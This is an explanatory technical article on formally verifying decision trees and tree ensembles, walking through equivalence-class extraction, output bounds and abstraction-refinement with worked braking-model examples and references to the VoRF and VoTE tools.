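# Formal verification of decision trees and tree ensembles for safety arguments

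## Tree models and the requirements placed on them

Formal verification of tree ensembles uses mathematical proof to establish whether a machine-learned model made of decision trees obeys a stated rule on every possible input. Decision trees and tree ensembles are a standard choice for tabular data, such as sensor readings, medical measurements or loan applications. They also interest researchers concerned with aircraft, vehicles and medical equipment, because trees are simple enough for a program to analyse all of their behaviour, at least when the model is small. The analysis produces either a proof that the model obeys the rule or an input for which it does not, and engineers can use both kinds of result when arguing that a system containing the model is safe.

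### Decision trees and ensembles

A decision tree is a function that applies a series of yes-or-no tests to an input. The input is a list of n numbers, x = (x1, ..., xn), and each test compares one of them with a fixed threshold. The answer leads either to another test or to a leaf, which holds the output. The depth d of a tree is the largest number of tests on any route to a leaf. A tree of depth d has at most 2^d leaves, and L denotes the actual number. A learning algorithm chooses the tests, thresholds and leaf values from training examples.

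Suppose a car computes a braking score from two inputs, the distance to the nearest obstacle in metres and its own speed in metres per second. A small tree might first test whether the distance is at most 20. If it is, the tree outputs 0.9. Otherwise, it tests whether the speed is at most 15 and outputs 0.1 if it is and 0.6 if not. This tree has depth 2 and three leaves. The leaf with output 0.6 covers all inputs with a distance above 20 and a speed above 15. Such a region, defined by one interval per input, is called a box. Each leaf corresponds to one box. The boxes do not overlap and together cover the whole input space, so three cases describe the tree's output on infinitely many inputs.

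A single tree that fits its training examples very closely tends to do worse on new ones, a fault known as overfitting. The usual remedy is to combine many trees. A tree ensemble with B trees computes

f(x) = p(t1(x) + t2(x) + ... + tB(x)),

where t1 to tB are the trees and p is a final function of their sum. Give the braking example a second tree with a single test: a speed of at most 2 yields 0.0, and anything faster yields 0.7. Let p divide by the number of trees, and let the car brake when the result is 0.5 or more. At 10 metres and 8 metres per second the trees add up to 1.6, the result is 0.8, and the car brakes. At 10 metres and 1 metre per second they add up to 0.9, the result is 0.45, and the car rolls on. The first tree alone would have braked in both cases. A rule that holds for one tree can fail for the sum, which is why a verifier has to consider the trees together.

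The two main kinds of ensemble come from different training methods. In a random forest, the trees grow separately, with some randomness so that they don't all make the same mistakes. *Random Forests* (Breiman, 2001) describes a procedure in which each tree learns from its own random sample of the training data and each test may use only a small random group of the inputs. The trees grow to full size without pruning, so they are usually deep, and they vote on the class. *Ensembles*, a chapter in the documentation of the widely used Python library scikit-learn, instead describes forests that average the trees' probabilities, and p is then a division by B. The two rules can choose different classes, so a verifier has to reproduce whichever one the deployed model uses. If three trees give a class the probabilities 0.51, 0.51 and 0, that class wins the vote by two to one but loses under averaging,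 with a mean of 0.34.

A gradient boosting machine grows its trees in sequence, and each new tree corrects the sum of those before it. If the right answer for a training example is 10 and the trees so far add up to 7, the next tree is trained to predict the remaining 3. The algorithm usually shrinks each tree's output by a constant factor so that no single tree dominates. For measures of error other than the squared difference, the new tree is trained to predict the negative gradient, the direction in which the error falls fastest, which gives the method its name. Boosted trees are usually shallow and predict poorly on their own, so the model's accuracy comes from adding many of them.

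When boosting serves to choose between classes, the raw sums are not yet probabilities. With m classes there is one sum per class, y1 to ym, and p is often the softmax function, which turns the sum for class i into

e^(yi) / (e^(y1) + ... + e^(ym)).

Softmax turns sums of 2 and 0, for example, into probabilities of about 0.88 and 0.12. It never changes the order of the classes, so a verifier can leave it out and compare the sums directly when checking only which class is predicted, but not when checking a rule about the probabilities themselves. Classification can also increase the number of trees. With more than two classes, the older of scikit-learn's two boosting classifiers trains one tree per class in every round, so 100 rounds on ten classes produce 1,000 trees to analyse.

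*Introduction to Boosted Trees*, the tutorial for another widely used library, XGBoost, explains that random forests and boosted trees "are really the same models" and differ only in how they are trained. Verification starts after training, so the same tool can in principle handle both.

### What a test set leaves open

Developers usually judge a trained model on a test set, a collection of examples held back from training. The share of correct answers estimates how often the model will be right on similar inputs. It cannot establish that a rule holds for all inputs, because the test set leaves out nearly all of them. The braking ensemble above would pass any test set that contained no slow car close to an obstacle.

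In *Notes on Structured Programming*, Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplies two 27-bit integers. It has 2^54 possible inputs, and testing them all at some tens of microseconds per multiplication would take more than 10,000 years. He concluded that software testing serves "to show the presence of bugs, but never to show their absence", and proposed reasoning from a mechanism's internal structure instead of treating it as a black box.

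*Verification of the learned model*, Khlaaf and Ryan's guidance on autonomous vehicles published by the University of York, defines formal verification as using mathematical methods to establish whether a system satisfies some requirements. It adds that formal methods traditionally presuppose that engineers determine what a program does through the way they design it, and that this does not hold for machine-learning systems as a whole. For example, nobody wrote down why a threshold in a trained tree is 20 and not 23. Engineers can still compare the finished model with a separately written requirement. This is feasible for a tree ensemble because the input space divides into finitely many boxes with a constant output on each, which a program can list and check.

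A verifier is sound if it never reports a requirement as met when it is not. It is complete if, given enough time, it always reaches a definite answer. A method that only computes outer limits on the output can be sound without being complete. If the limits fall within what the requirement allows, the model meets the requirement. If they do not, the model may still meet it, but the method gives no definite answer. A safety argument needs a sound verifier, because an unsound "pass" is worse than no answer. A counterexample is a concrete input on which the model breaks the requirement, such as the car at 10 metres and 1 metre per second. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the model on it, whereas accepting a "pass" requires trusting the verifier.

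### Choosing a model that one can verify

*Formal Verification of Random Forests in Safety-Critical Applications* (2018), by John Törnblom and Simin Nadjm-Tehrani, presented VoRF, the Verifier of Random Forests. Törnblom has worked on avionics at the Swedish aerospace company Saab since 2014, according to KTH's profile *John Törnblom*, and Nadjm-Tehrani is a computer scientist at Linköping University. Their starting point was that companies in safety-critical fields could not argue convincingly that software with machine-learned parts was safe and correct.

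Most research on the problem at that time dealt with neural networks, and the results were mixed. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani recount a failed attempt to verify a pendulum-balancing network with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a logical formula containing arithmetic can be made true. Another group had trained a network to play the video game Pong, extracted a single decision tree from it, and verified the tree within seconds. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani concluded that one should select models for "their simplicity rather than their expressiveness". They doubted that one tree would be enough for harder problems, and chose forests.

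This reverses the usual order, in which developers pick the most accurate model and look for assurance afterwards, and it can reduce accuracy. The best forest in the 2018 experiments correctly classified 96.4% of a test set of handwritten digits, a task on which good neural networks exceed 99%. Whether the loss is acceptable depends on the use. For a problem with a handful of well-understood sensor inputs, a forest may be nearly as accurate, and a proof about it is much easier to get.

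*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* (2019), by the same two researchers, presents a successor tool, VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles), which covers gradient boosting machines as well as random forests. John Törnblom's staff page at Linköping University lists a 2025 doctoral thesis on formal reasoning about tree ensembles and a 2026 article on explaining their predictions.

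### What a requirement looks like

A requirement specifies which outputs are allowed for which inputs. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's *An Abstraction-Refinement Approach to Formal Verification of Tree Ensembles* formally defines a requirement as a set P of allowed pairs (x, y). A model f meets the requirement if (x, f(x)) belongs to P for every input x that the requirement covers. Published work on tree ensembles mostly checks three kinds of requirements: output range, local robustness and domain rules.

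An output range requirement sets a lower and an upper limit for each output, and f(x) must stay between them for every x. This can be a serious requirement for a steering angle or a drug dose. It is almost trivial for class probabilities, because averages of numbers between 0 and 1 also lie between 0 and 1, as do softmax outputs. A failure there would suggest a damaged model file or a programming error. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani (2018) took the name "global safety" for this property from earlier literature, but remarked that a safety engineer might find it a misnomer.

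A model is locally robust at an input x if its predicted class c(x) stays the same for every input within a margin ε of x. Formally, c(x + δ) = c(x) for every list of disturbances δ = (δ1, ..., δn) in which each δi lies strictly between −ε and ε, so all n inputs may shift at once by different amounts. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (2019) uses an equivalent definition, in which the model is robust at x when the smallest change to the input that flips the class is no smaller than ε. In the braking example, a car 50 metres from the obstacle at 10 metres per second gets the score 0.4, and so does every input within 2 units of it, so the decision is robust there for ε = 2. At 21 metres and the same speed the score is also 0.4, but at 20 metres it rises to 0.8 and the car brakes, so the decision at 21 metres is not robust for ε = 2.

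No model with more than one class can be robust everywhere, because points just beside the boundary between classes always fail. Researchers therefore check robustness at selected points, usually those of the test set, and often also require the predicted class to be correct. The results can differ greatly from test accuracy. In one of the 2018 experiments, the task was to predict from six inputs whether two vehicles would collide. A forest of 25 trees with depth 20 was right on 94.5% of the 3,000 test points, yet at a margin of 0.05 it was robust at only 29.6%. So for at least 64.9% of the points, the forest was right but classified some nearby input differently. Not all of these are faults, because robustness at a point assumes that the true answer does not change within the margin, and a small change in speed or direction can turn a collision into a miss. The assumption is easier to accept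 for images. In the digit experiments, the forest misclassified one image after a change to a single pixel that was too faint to see.

Domain rules come from knowledge of the task. "If the obstacle is close, brake" becomes a requirement once someone has decided what "close" and "brake" mean in numbers, for example that f(x) must be at least 0.5 whenever the distance is at most 20. The set P then contains every pair whose distance is above 20 or whose output is at least 0.5. The braking ensemble breaks this rule, and the slow car at 10 metres is the counterexample. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (Devos, Meert and Davis, 2020) notes that models must often meet fairness or legal requirements too, and says that earlier methods dealt exclusively with robustness and generating inputs that fool the model. This is slightly overstated, since VoRF already let users write checkers for their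 own rules in Python, although its published experiments covered only range and robustness.

Some useful rules compare the model's outputs on two inputs, so they cannot be expressed as a set of allowed input-output pairs. For example, a higher credit score should never lower the chance of a loan, all else being equal. Scikit-learn can enforce such a rule while training some boosted models, but not for problems with more than two classes. In other cases, a verifier has to analyze two copies of the model at once.

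A safety argument is a structured case, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Software standards in aviation and other fields call for requirements that a reviewer can trace from a hazard to the software that must prevent it, and then to the evidence that it does. Without these links, a reviewer cannot tell whether a proof is relevant to the hazard.

Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani warned in 2018 that compliance with output range and robustness alone is generally not enough to ensure safety, and that safety engineers typically have richer requirements. For example, a model that gives a braking score of 0 for every input never brakes the car, yet it passes both checks at every point because its score stays within the range of 0 to 1 and its decision never changes under any disturbance. The correct-label version of robustness would expose this model only at the recorded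 points where braking was the right answer and within ε of them, whereas the rule about close obstacles covers every distance up to 20 metres.

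## Extracting the equivalence classes

A trained model file stores tests, thresholds and leaf values, but not boxes, so a verifier that checks a tree ensemble box by box must first work them out. An engineer can do the same by hand for a small model. The example here is a new braking model with two inputs, the distance r to an obstacle, between 0 and 10, and the speed s, between 0 and 100. Two trees each contribute a number, and the final function p leaves their sum unchanged. A higher sum favours braking.

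- Tree 1 gives +3 if r ≤ 2. Otherwise it gives −2 if s ≤ 60 and +1 if s > 60.
- Tree 2 gives −2 if s ≤ 40. Otherwise it gives +2 if r ≤ 5 and −1 if r > 5.

### The boxes of one tree

Extraction starts at the root of the tree with the whole input space, here 0 ≤ r ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 100, and each test narrows one interval. The test r ≤ 2 at the top of tree 1 separates the inputs with 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 from those with 2 < r ≤ 10, and s keeps its full range on both sides. The side with r ≤ 2 is a leaf, so its box is complete. On the other side, the test s ≤ 60 splits the speed interval into 0 ≤ s ≤ 60 and 60 < s ≤ 100, which gives the boxes of the remaining two leaves.

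*Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* gives the general rule. Here (l, u] means all numbers above l and up to and including u. If a box has the interval (l, u] for some input, and the next test checks whether that input is at most c, then the yes branch gets (l, min(u, c)], the no branch gets (max(l, c), u], and all other intervals stay the same. The minimum and maximum matter when a route tests the same input more than once. For example, on the yes branch of r ≤ 5, a further test r ≤ 7 leaves the interval unchanged on its yes branch and empty on its no branch, because no number is at most 5 and above 7. Such dead branches are rare in a single trained tree but common with several trees.

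A program that copies the list of n intervals at every node does work proportional to the number of nodes times n. It can avoid the copying by keeping one list in memory, changing one end of one interval on the way down the tree, and restoring the old end on the way back up. The work is then proportional to the number of nodes, which is 2L − 1 for a tree with L leaves.

Which end an interval includes depends on how the model handles an input equal to the threshold. In *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models*, such an input goes to the yes branch, so each interval includes its upper end. Other work uses tests of the form x < c, so the intervals include their lower end. An extractor that mixes up the two conventions puts inputs lying exactly on a threshold into the wrong box. For example, at r = 2 and s = 50 the braking model outputs 3 + 2 = 5, but an extractor that treated r = 2 as above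 the threshold would report −2 + 2 = 0.

The result covers only the starting box, which the user chooses. VoRF, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2018 tool, accepts infinite bounds, so an engineer can check every possible input value. More often, the box reflects the range of the sensors or the data. *Formal verification of tree-based machine learning models for lateral spreading* (2026), a study of a model that predicts sideways ground movement in earthquakes, notes that its guarantees hold only within the chosen domain and that the model is extrapolating outside it.

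### Combining the trees

An input to an ensemble reaches one leaf in each of the B trees, so the inputs that follow a given path combination form the intersection of B leaf boxes. To intersect two boxes, the program takes the larger lower end and the smaller upper end for each input variable. If the resulting lower end is greater than or equal to the upper end for any variable, the intersection is empty and the combination is infeasible.

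The loan model in *Quantitative Verification of Fairness in Tree Ensembles* (Zhao, Toda and Kitamura, 2025) has three trees with three, four and two leaves, and its inputs are income, race (coded from 0 to 4) and age. An applicant with income 500, race code 1 and age 40 falls into the box with income from 300 up to 600, race code below 2 and age below 50. The first tree sets the lower limit on income and the limit on race, the second sets the upper limit on income, and the third sets the limit on age. The model has 3 × 4 × 2 = 24 path combinations, but intersecting the paths shows that only 12 are feasible. For instance, the second tree tests whether applicants with an income of 600 or more are under 50, and the third tree tests this for everyone, so any combination in which the two results differ is infeasible.

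Listing all combinations and discarding the infeasible ones afterwards would work for 24, but not for long. The usual method goes through the trees one after another, carrying a box X and a partial sum y:

```
visit(b, X, y):
    if b > B:
        output the class (X, p(y))
    otherwise, for each leaf of tree b, with box Z and value v:
        if X ∩ Z is not empty:
            visit(b + 1, X ∩ Z, y + v)
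```

The extraction begins with visit(1, input domain, 0). The program works depth-first, following one choice of leaves to the last tree before it goes back to try the next.

It is safe to drop a combination as soon as the intersection is empty, because intersecting an empty set with more boxes always gives an empty set. Each further tree multiplies the number of combinations skipped by its number of leaves. If eight more trees with three leaves each followed the two braking trees, there would be 3^10 = 59,049 path combinations, and each infeasible pair of leaves in the first two trees would eliminate 3^8 = 6,561 of them in one step.

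A program can also send X down the next tree instead of comparing it with every leaf box. If all of X satisfies a test, the program follows only the yes branch, and if none of X does, it follows only the no branch. Otherwise it cuts X at the threshold and sends each part down its own branch. This skips every subtree that X cannot reach.

*Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026), a paper on dividing a prediction into contributions from individual inputs, describes the ensemble as a single tree, possibly very large, whose leaves are the non-empty intersections of the original trees' leaves. It also gives a faster method that picks a leaf in each tree separately without checking whether the leaves intersect. That method may choose a combination that no input can reach, so its ranges contain the exact ones but may be wider.

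### The braking model worked in full

The program starts with the box 0 ≤ r ≤ 10, 0 ≤ s ≤ 100 and a sum of 0. It takes the yes branch first at every test.

In tree 1, the yes branch of r ≤ 2 leads to the leaf +3, with 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 and any speed. The program takes this box into tree 2, where the test s ≤ 40 splits it. The slower part reaches the leaf −2 and becomes class 1, with the sum 3 − 2 = +1. The faster part goes on to the test r ≤ 5. Every point in it has r ≤ 2, so only the yes branch is possible, and class 2 has the sum 3 + 2 = +5. The program drops the combination of +3 and −1 because it would need a distance both at most 2 and above 5.

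The program then returns to tree 1 and takes the branches r > 2 and s ≤ 60, which lead to the leaf −2 with 2 < r ≤ 10 and 0 ≤ s ≤ 60. The test s ≤ 40 in tree 2 splits this box. The slower part is class 3, with the sum −4. Its speed interval ends at 40, so the threshold of 60 from tree 1 does not appear in its bounds. The test r ≤ 5 splits the faster part into class 4, with the sum 0, and class 5, with the sum −3.

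The last leaf of tree 1 has the value +1 and covers the box 2 < r ≤ 10 and 60 < s ≤ 100. No point in this box satisfies s ≤ 40, so the program drops the combination of +1 and −2. The test r ≤ 5 then splits the box into class 6, with sum +3, and class 7, with sum 0.

| Class | Tree 1 | Tree 2 | Distance r | Speed s | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +3 | −2 | 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 | 0 ≤ s ≤ 40 | +1 |
| 2 | +3 | +2 | 0 ≤ r ≤ 2 | 40 < s ≤ 100 | +5 |
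| 3 | −2 | −2 | 2 < r ≤ 10 | 0 ≤ s ≤ 40 | −4 |
| 4 | −2 | +2 | 2 < r ≤ 5 | 40 < s ≤ 60 | 0 |
| 5 | −2 | −1 | 5 < r ≤ 10 | 40 < s ≤ 60 | −3 |
| 6 | +1 | +2 | 2 < r ≤ 5 | 60 < s ≤ 100 | +3 |
| 7 | +1 | −1 | 5 < r ≤ 10 | 60 < s ≤ 100 | 0 |

Seven of the nine path combinations are feasible. An extractor that kept the other two would report the sums 3 − 1 = +2 and 1 − 2 = −1, which the model never produces. As a simple check, the areas of the seven boxes (80, 120, 320, 60, 100, 120 and 200) add up to 1,000, the area of the whole input space. A missing box would make the total too small.

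### VoTE's pipeline and visiting order

VoTE extracts the classes in a pipeline. The first stage pairs the whole input domain with an output of zero. Each tree then has a refining stage, which takes a pair, splits its box according to the tree's tests, adds the matching leaf value to the output for each piece, and passes the new pairs on. A final stage applies the function p to the output, for example division by B for a random forest. The property checker then compares each resulting class with the requirement.

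For the braking model, the stage for tree 1 turns one pair into three, and the stage for tree 2 turns those three into seven. VoTE sends each piece to the end of the pipeline before starting the next, so the property checker receives the classes one at a time and VoTE can stop at the first violation.

The depth-first order also saves memory, because the program stores only its current position in each tree. *Scaling up Memory-Efficient Formal Verification Tools for Tree Ensembles* (Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani, 2021) points out that the recursion is never deeper than the number of trees, so memory use grows linearly with B. One of the algorithms in *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* instead combines the first two trees completely, stores every surviving intersection, combines that list with the third tree, and so on. Both approaches produce the same classes, but the stored list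 can become very long.

The order of the trees does not affect the classes, but it can affect how many boxes the program creates. Suppose the braking model had a third tree with the single test r ≤ 2. If that tree came last, the program would create 3, then 7, then 7 boxes, or 17 in all. If it came first, the program would create 2, then 3, then 7, or 12 in all. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani explain that VoTE takes the trees in the order the model file lists them, and that a user can change the order by rearranging the file.

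Within each tree, VoRF walked the branches depth-first. VoTE adds the rule that when a test cuts the current box in two, it visits the smaller slice first. The two slices differ in only one interval, so the smaller slice is the one where that interval is shorter. In the braking model, the test s ≤ 60 leaves a speed interval of length 60 on the yes branch and 40 on the no branch, so VoTE would follow the no branch first. Applying this rule throughout produces the classes in the order 1, 2, 6, 7, 4, 5, 3.

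When a model meets its requirement, a program that lists every class has to visit them all, whatever the order. The rule can save visits only when a class violates the requirement, and even then it may not. If only class 6 broke the requirement, the program would find it on the third visit instead of the sixth, but if only class 3 did, the program would find it last instead of third.

The rule should help with local robustness because the starting box is centred on a test point. The first cut along any input therefore leaves the point in the larger slice, unless the threshold runs exactly through it. The smaller slice contains only inputs on the far side of a threshold from the point, and the model's decision cannot change without crossing a threshold. Timed experiments are needed to measure how much time the rule saves.

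### Equal paths and equal outputs

In practice, an equivalence class is the set of inputs that follow one feasible path combination. The project page *VoTE (Verifier of Tree Ensembles)* instead defines equivalence classes as "sets of points in the input domain that yield the same output". Under that definition, classes 4 and 7 of the braking model would be a single class, because both have the output 0. VoTE emits them separately because different leaves produce the two zeros (−2 + 2 in class 4 and +1 − 1 in class 7). The formal problem statement in Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani's 2018 paper is closer to what VoTE produces, because the problem is to find the set of inputs belonging to each path combination.

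Merging classes 4 and 7, which both output 0, would also produce a class that is not a box, because their boxes touch only at the corner where r = 5 and s = 60. The smallest box that contains both, 2 < r ≤ 10 and 40 < s ≤ 100, also contains class 5, with output −3, and class 6, with output +3. Keeping the classes separate means checking the same output twice, but it lets a program describe each class with n intervals.

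Some applications group the boxes afterwards. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026), which looks for the smallest change to an input that alters the model's decision, groups all boxes with the same predicted label and searches for the box nearest to the input that has the desired label. If the braking model braked whenever the sum was positive, classes 1, 2 and 6 would form one group and the other four another.

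A program can also divide the input space more finely than the path combinations do. The braking model has the thresholds 2 and 5 for r and 40 and 60 for s. Extending these four threshold lines across the whole input space gives a 3 × 3 grid. No threshold cuts through a grid cell, so the output is constant on each cell, and the program could verify the model by evaluating it at one point per cell without tracing any paths.

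But two of the twelve borders between neighbouring cells are unnecessary. The threshold of 60 matters only when r > 2, so class 2 covers two grid cells. The threshold of 5 matters only when s > 40, so class 3 also covers two. The model therefore has nine grid cells, seven equivalence classes and six different outputs. There are also nine path combinations, but this is a coincidence, because two of them are empty whereas every grid cell contains inputs.

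If the ensemble uses k1 different thresholds for the first input, k2 for the second and so on, the grid has (k1 + 1) × (k2 + 1) × ... × (kn + 1) cells. Ten inputs with nine thresholds each give 10 billion cells. A grid can still be convenient for one tree at a time. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (2025), which splits a model's output into contributions from single inputs and groups of inputs, builds a grid from each tree's thresholds because the method's mathematical constraints are easier to handle there. For tree 1 of the braking model, that grid would have four cells, compared with the tree's three leaves.

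### Why the boxes leave nothing out

A proof that checks every class covers every input only if the classes do. Zhao and colleagues state the necessary facts as a lemma, which they describe as implicit in earlier work, and give no proof. For any tree ensemble:

1. The boxes of the path combinations together cover the whole input space.
2. The boxes of two different path combinations have no point in common.
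3. All inputs in the same box receive the same output.

The proof begins with a single tree. Each test has exactly one answer for a given input, so the input follows one route from the root to one leaf. A leaf's box is the set of inputs that satisfy every condition on the route to it, so the input lies in the box of the leaf it reaches. It lies in no other leaf's box, because the routes to any two leaves split at some test, where one requires the answer yes and the other requires no.

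In an ensemble of B trees, any input x reaches one leaf in each tree, and these B leaves form a path combination. Since x lies in the box of each leaf, it lies in the intersection of the boxes, which proves the first statement.

For the second, suppose x lay in the boxes of two different path combinations. The combinations would differ in at least one tree, so x would lie in the boxes of two different leaves of that tree, which is impossible.

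For the third, every input in the box of a path combination reaches the same leaf in each tree. The trees therefore contribute the same B values for all of these inputs, so the sum and the output of p are also the same.

The lemma still holds when some combinations are infeasible, because their boxes are empty and neither cover nor overlap anything. The proof also works for tests on more than one input. A tree with the test r + s ≤ 50 would still divide the input space without gaps or overlaps, but the pieces would no longer be boxes. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani restrict their method to tests on one input, the kind that scikit-learn and similar libraries typically use.

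The third statement also holds under floating-point rounding, provided that the verifier repeats the model's calculation exactly. Adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits of the result. VoRF therefore follows scikit-learn in using 32-bit numbers and adding up the values from all the trees before dividing by B. Another library might divide each tree's value before adding.

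When an input can take only certain values, the extraction may produce classes that contain no real inputs. For example, if a speed sensor reports whole numbers and the trees contain the thresholds 40.2 and 40.8, there may be a class for speeds between the two. A requirement that holds for all classes still holds for all real readings. But if it fails only in a class that no reading can fall in, the counterexample is spurious, and the user has to specify which values are possible.

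### Boxes that meet in pairs

To decide whether a path combination is feasible, it is enough to check its B boxes two at a time. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* proves that if every two boxes in a collection share a point, then all of them share a point, and their intersection is also a box.

If every two of the intervals (l1, u1], ..., (lB, uB] on a line overlap, then all of them share at least one point. Let l be the largest lower end and u the smallest upper end. Then l < u, because l and u belong either to two intervals that overlap or to the same nonempty interval. So (l, u] is not empty, and it lies inside every interval because no lower end is above l and no upper end is below u.

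With n inputs, the same argument applies to each input separately. If every two of the B boxes share a point, their intervals overlap for every input, so for each input some number lies in all B intervals. These n numbers are the coordinates of a point that lies in all B boxes.

This last step works because a box constrains each input separately, so one can choose each coordinate independently. It can fail for other shapes, such as the three sides of a triangle, where any two sides share a corner but no point lies on all three.

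In the loan model, the applicant with income 500 lies in three leaf boxes: income at least 300 with race code below 2, income below 600 with race code below 3, and age below 50. Each pair overlaps, so by the lemma all three have a common part. Its income range runs from the largest lower end, 300, to the smallest upper end, 600, which are the limits found earlier.

It follows that every infeasible path combination contains two leaves with contradictory conditions on the same input. One leaf requires the input to be above some threshold, and the other requires it to be at or below the same threshold or a lower one, as with r > 5 and r ≤ 2 in the braking model. A program can therefore record once which pairs of leaves overlap and use the record to check every combination. With 100 trees, each combination has 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 pairs to look up. The depth-first extraction does not need this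 record because it keeps a running intersection, but *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* represents the record as a graph of overlapping leaves and builds its verifier on that graph.

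## Checking the classes against a requirement

Once a program can produce the equivalence classes, the simplest verifier runs a property checker on them one at a time. If every class passes, the model meets the requirement. The verifier stops at the first class that fails, and any input from that class is a counterexample.

The braking model should favour braking when an obstacle is near, so one sensible rule is that r ≤ 2 implies a score above 0. Only classes 1 and 2 contain inputs with r ≤ 2, and their scores are +1 and +5, so the rule holds. A second rule requires a score above 0 whenever r ≤ 4 and s > 50. It applies to parts of classes 2, 4 and 6, which score +5, 0 and +3, so class 4 breaks the rule. The input r = 3, s = 55 is a counterexample, since tree 1 contributes −2 and tree 2 contributes +2, giving a score of 0.

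The extraction should start from the inputs the rule covers, here the box with r ≤ 4 and s > 50, rather than the whole input space. The full box of class 4 runs from r = 2 to r = 5, so the rule covers only some of its inputs. The output 0 is a fault at r = 3 but not at r = 4.5, and a checker that tested only one point of the box could miss the fault.

This exact check is sound and complete, but a large model can have more classes than any computer could list. Much of the checking is unnecessary if the outputs are far from any the requirement forbids.

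### Output bounds

*Formal Verification of Input-Output Mappings of Tree Ensembles* describes a cheaper check, which looks at each tree separately and uses only its smallest and largest leaf values. Given a region X, let mb be the smallest value among the leaves of tree b that inputs in X can reach, and Mb the largest. Then for every input x in X,

m1 + ... + mB ≤ t1(x) + ... + tB(x) ≤ M1 + ... + MB.

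Any x in X reaches exactly one leaf in each tree b. Because x is in X, that leaf is reachable from X, so tb(x) is at least mb and at most Mb. Adding these inequalities over all B trees proves the result.

If the final function p preserves order, meaning a larger sum never gives a smaller output, then p(m1 + ... + mB) and p(M1 + ... + MB) are lower and upper limits on the model's output. Division by the number of trees and the sigmoid function 1/(1 + e^(−y)), which turns a single sum y into a probability, both preserve order. If the leaves hold several numbers, one for each class, the argument applies to each number separately.

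For the rule about r ≤ 2, the only reachable leaf of tree 1 is +3. Tree 2 can contribute −2 or +2, but not −1, which needs a distance above 5. The bounds are 3 − 2 = 1 and 3 + 2 = 5, so the rule holds, and we don't need to extract the classes to check it. If we included the unreachable leaves, the bounds would be −4 and 5, which are too wide to determine whether the rule holds.

The verifier visits each leaf once, so the work grows with B times L. For 25 trees with 1,024 leaves each, that is 25,600 leaves, compared with roughly 10^75 path combinations. The bounds also remain valid under floating-point rounding if the verifier adds the numbers in the same order as the model. Rounding never reverses the order of two numbers, so if the verifier's partial sum starts out no larger than the model's, it stays no larger after each addition.

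### Pass, Fail and Unsure

Output bounds define a set Y that contains every output the model gives on X, and possibly other values too. The property checker compares the pair (X, Y) with the requirement and gives one of three answers:

- **Pass** if the requirement allows every output in Y for every input in X.
- **Fail** if it allows no output in Y for any input in X.
- **Unsure** in all other cases.

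Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani formalize these rules in their paper on abstraction-refinement. A Pass is trustworthy because the true outputs are all in Y. After a Fail, every input in X is a counterexample. Suppose the braking model must give a positive score whenever r > 5. In that region, tree 1 can contribute −2 or +1 and tree 2 can contribute −2 or −1, so the score is between −4 and 0. It is never positive, so every input in the region violates the requirement.

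For the second rule, the region with r ≤ 4 and s > 50 reaches all three leaves of tree 1 but only the leaf +2 of tree 2. The bounds on the score are 0 and 5. The rule requires a score strictly above 0, so the answer is Unsure. If it required a score of at least 0, the same bounds would give a Pass.

In this case the region contains both good and bad inputs. An Unsure can also come from bounds that are too wide. For example, two trees might both test r ≤ 2. The first gives 1 on the yes branch and 0 on the no branch, and the second gives 0 and 1. Their sum is always 1, but the bounds are 0 and 2, because they add the trees' two smallest leaves and their two largest, and no input reaches both leaves in either pair.

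To check local robustness, the verifier computes bounds on every class's score over the box of all inputs within the margin ε of a test point. It returns Pass if the required class's lower bound exceeds every other class's upper bound, and Fail if some other class's lower bound exceeds the required class's upper bound. For example, suppose the braking model brakes when the score is positive. At r = 3, s = 70 the score is +3. With ε = 2, the box covers r from 1 to 5 and s from 68 to 72. In this box, tree 1 contributes +3 or +1 and tree 2 contributes +2, so the bounds are 3 and 5, and the decision to brake is robust.

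Users can write their own property checkers, so a proof also depends on code that VoTE's developers have never seen. If a checker returns Pass when it should return Unsure, the result is a false proof, and the output does not show the error.

### Splitting the region when the answer is Unsure

Abstraction-refinement combines the cheap bounds with the exact extraction. The verifier tries the bounds first. If the answer is Unsure, it splits the region along the leaves of one tree and tries again on each piece, where it knows that tree's contribution exactly and only has to bound the rest. Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani gave VoTE's algorithm in recursive form in their 2021 paper. In the notation of the extraction procedure, it amounts to:

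```
check(b, X, y):
    if b > B:
        Y = { p(y) }
    otherwise:
        Y = bounds on p(y + sum of trees b to B) over X
    if the property checker answers Pass or Fail for (X, Y):
        return that answer
    for each leaf of tree b, with box Z and value v:
        if X ∩ Z is not empty:
            if check(b + 1, X ∩ Z, y + v) is Fail:
                return Fail
    return Pass
```

The first call is check(1, X, 0), where X is the box of inputs that the rule covers.

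For the second braking rule, the first call returns the bounds 0 and 5 and the answer Unsure, so the verifier splits the region on tree 1. In the piece where r ≤ 2, tree 1 contributes +3 and both bounds are 5, so the answer is Pass. In the piece where 2 < r ≤ 4 and 50 < s ≤ 60, tree 1 contributes −2 and tree 2 can only add +2. Both bounds are 0, so the answer is Fail, and the verifier can report r = 3, s = 55 as a counterexample. It never checks the third piece, where s > 60.

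The verifier has to split on both trees if the margin around the robust decision at r = 3, s = 70 is widened to ε = 3. Since r can now come close to 6, tree 2 can contribute −1 as well as +2, and the bounds on the score are 0 and 5. Splitting on tree 1 settles the piece with r ≤ 2, where the score is 5, but the piece with r > 2 has bounds of 0 and 3 and is still Unsure. The verifier then splits this piece on tree 2. The score is 3 for r ≤ 5, a Pass, and 0 for r > 5, a Fail. For example, an obstacle at r = 5.5 with s = 70 changes the decision.

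As in plain extraction, the order of the trees affects only the amount of work. In 2019, Törnblom and Nadjm-Tehrani described the choice of tree as arbitrary and left a study of better orders for later. Their implementation at that time always split on the first tree before computing any bounds.

### Why the answer is right and always comes

The 2019 paper also left proofs of soundness and completeness to future work. For the procedure above, both are short.

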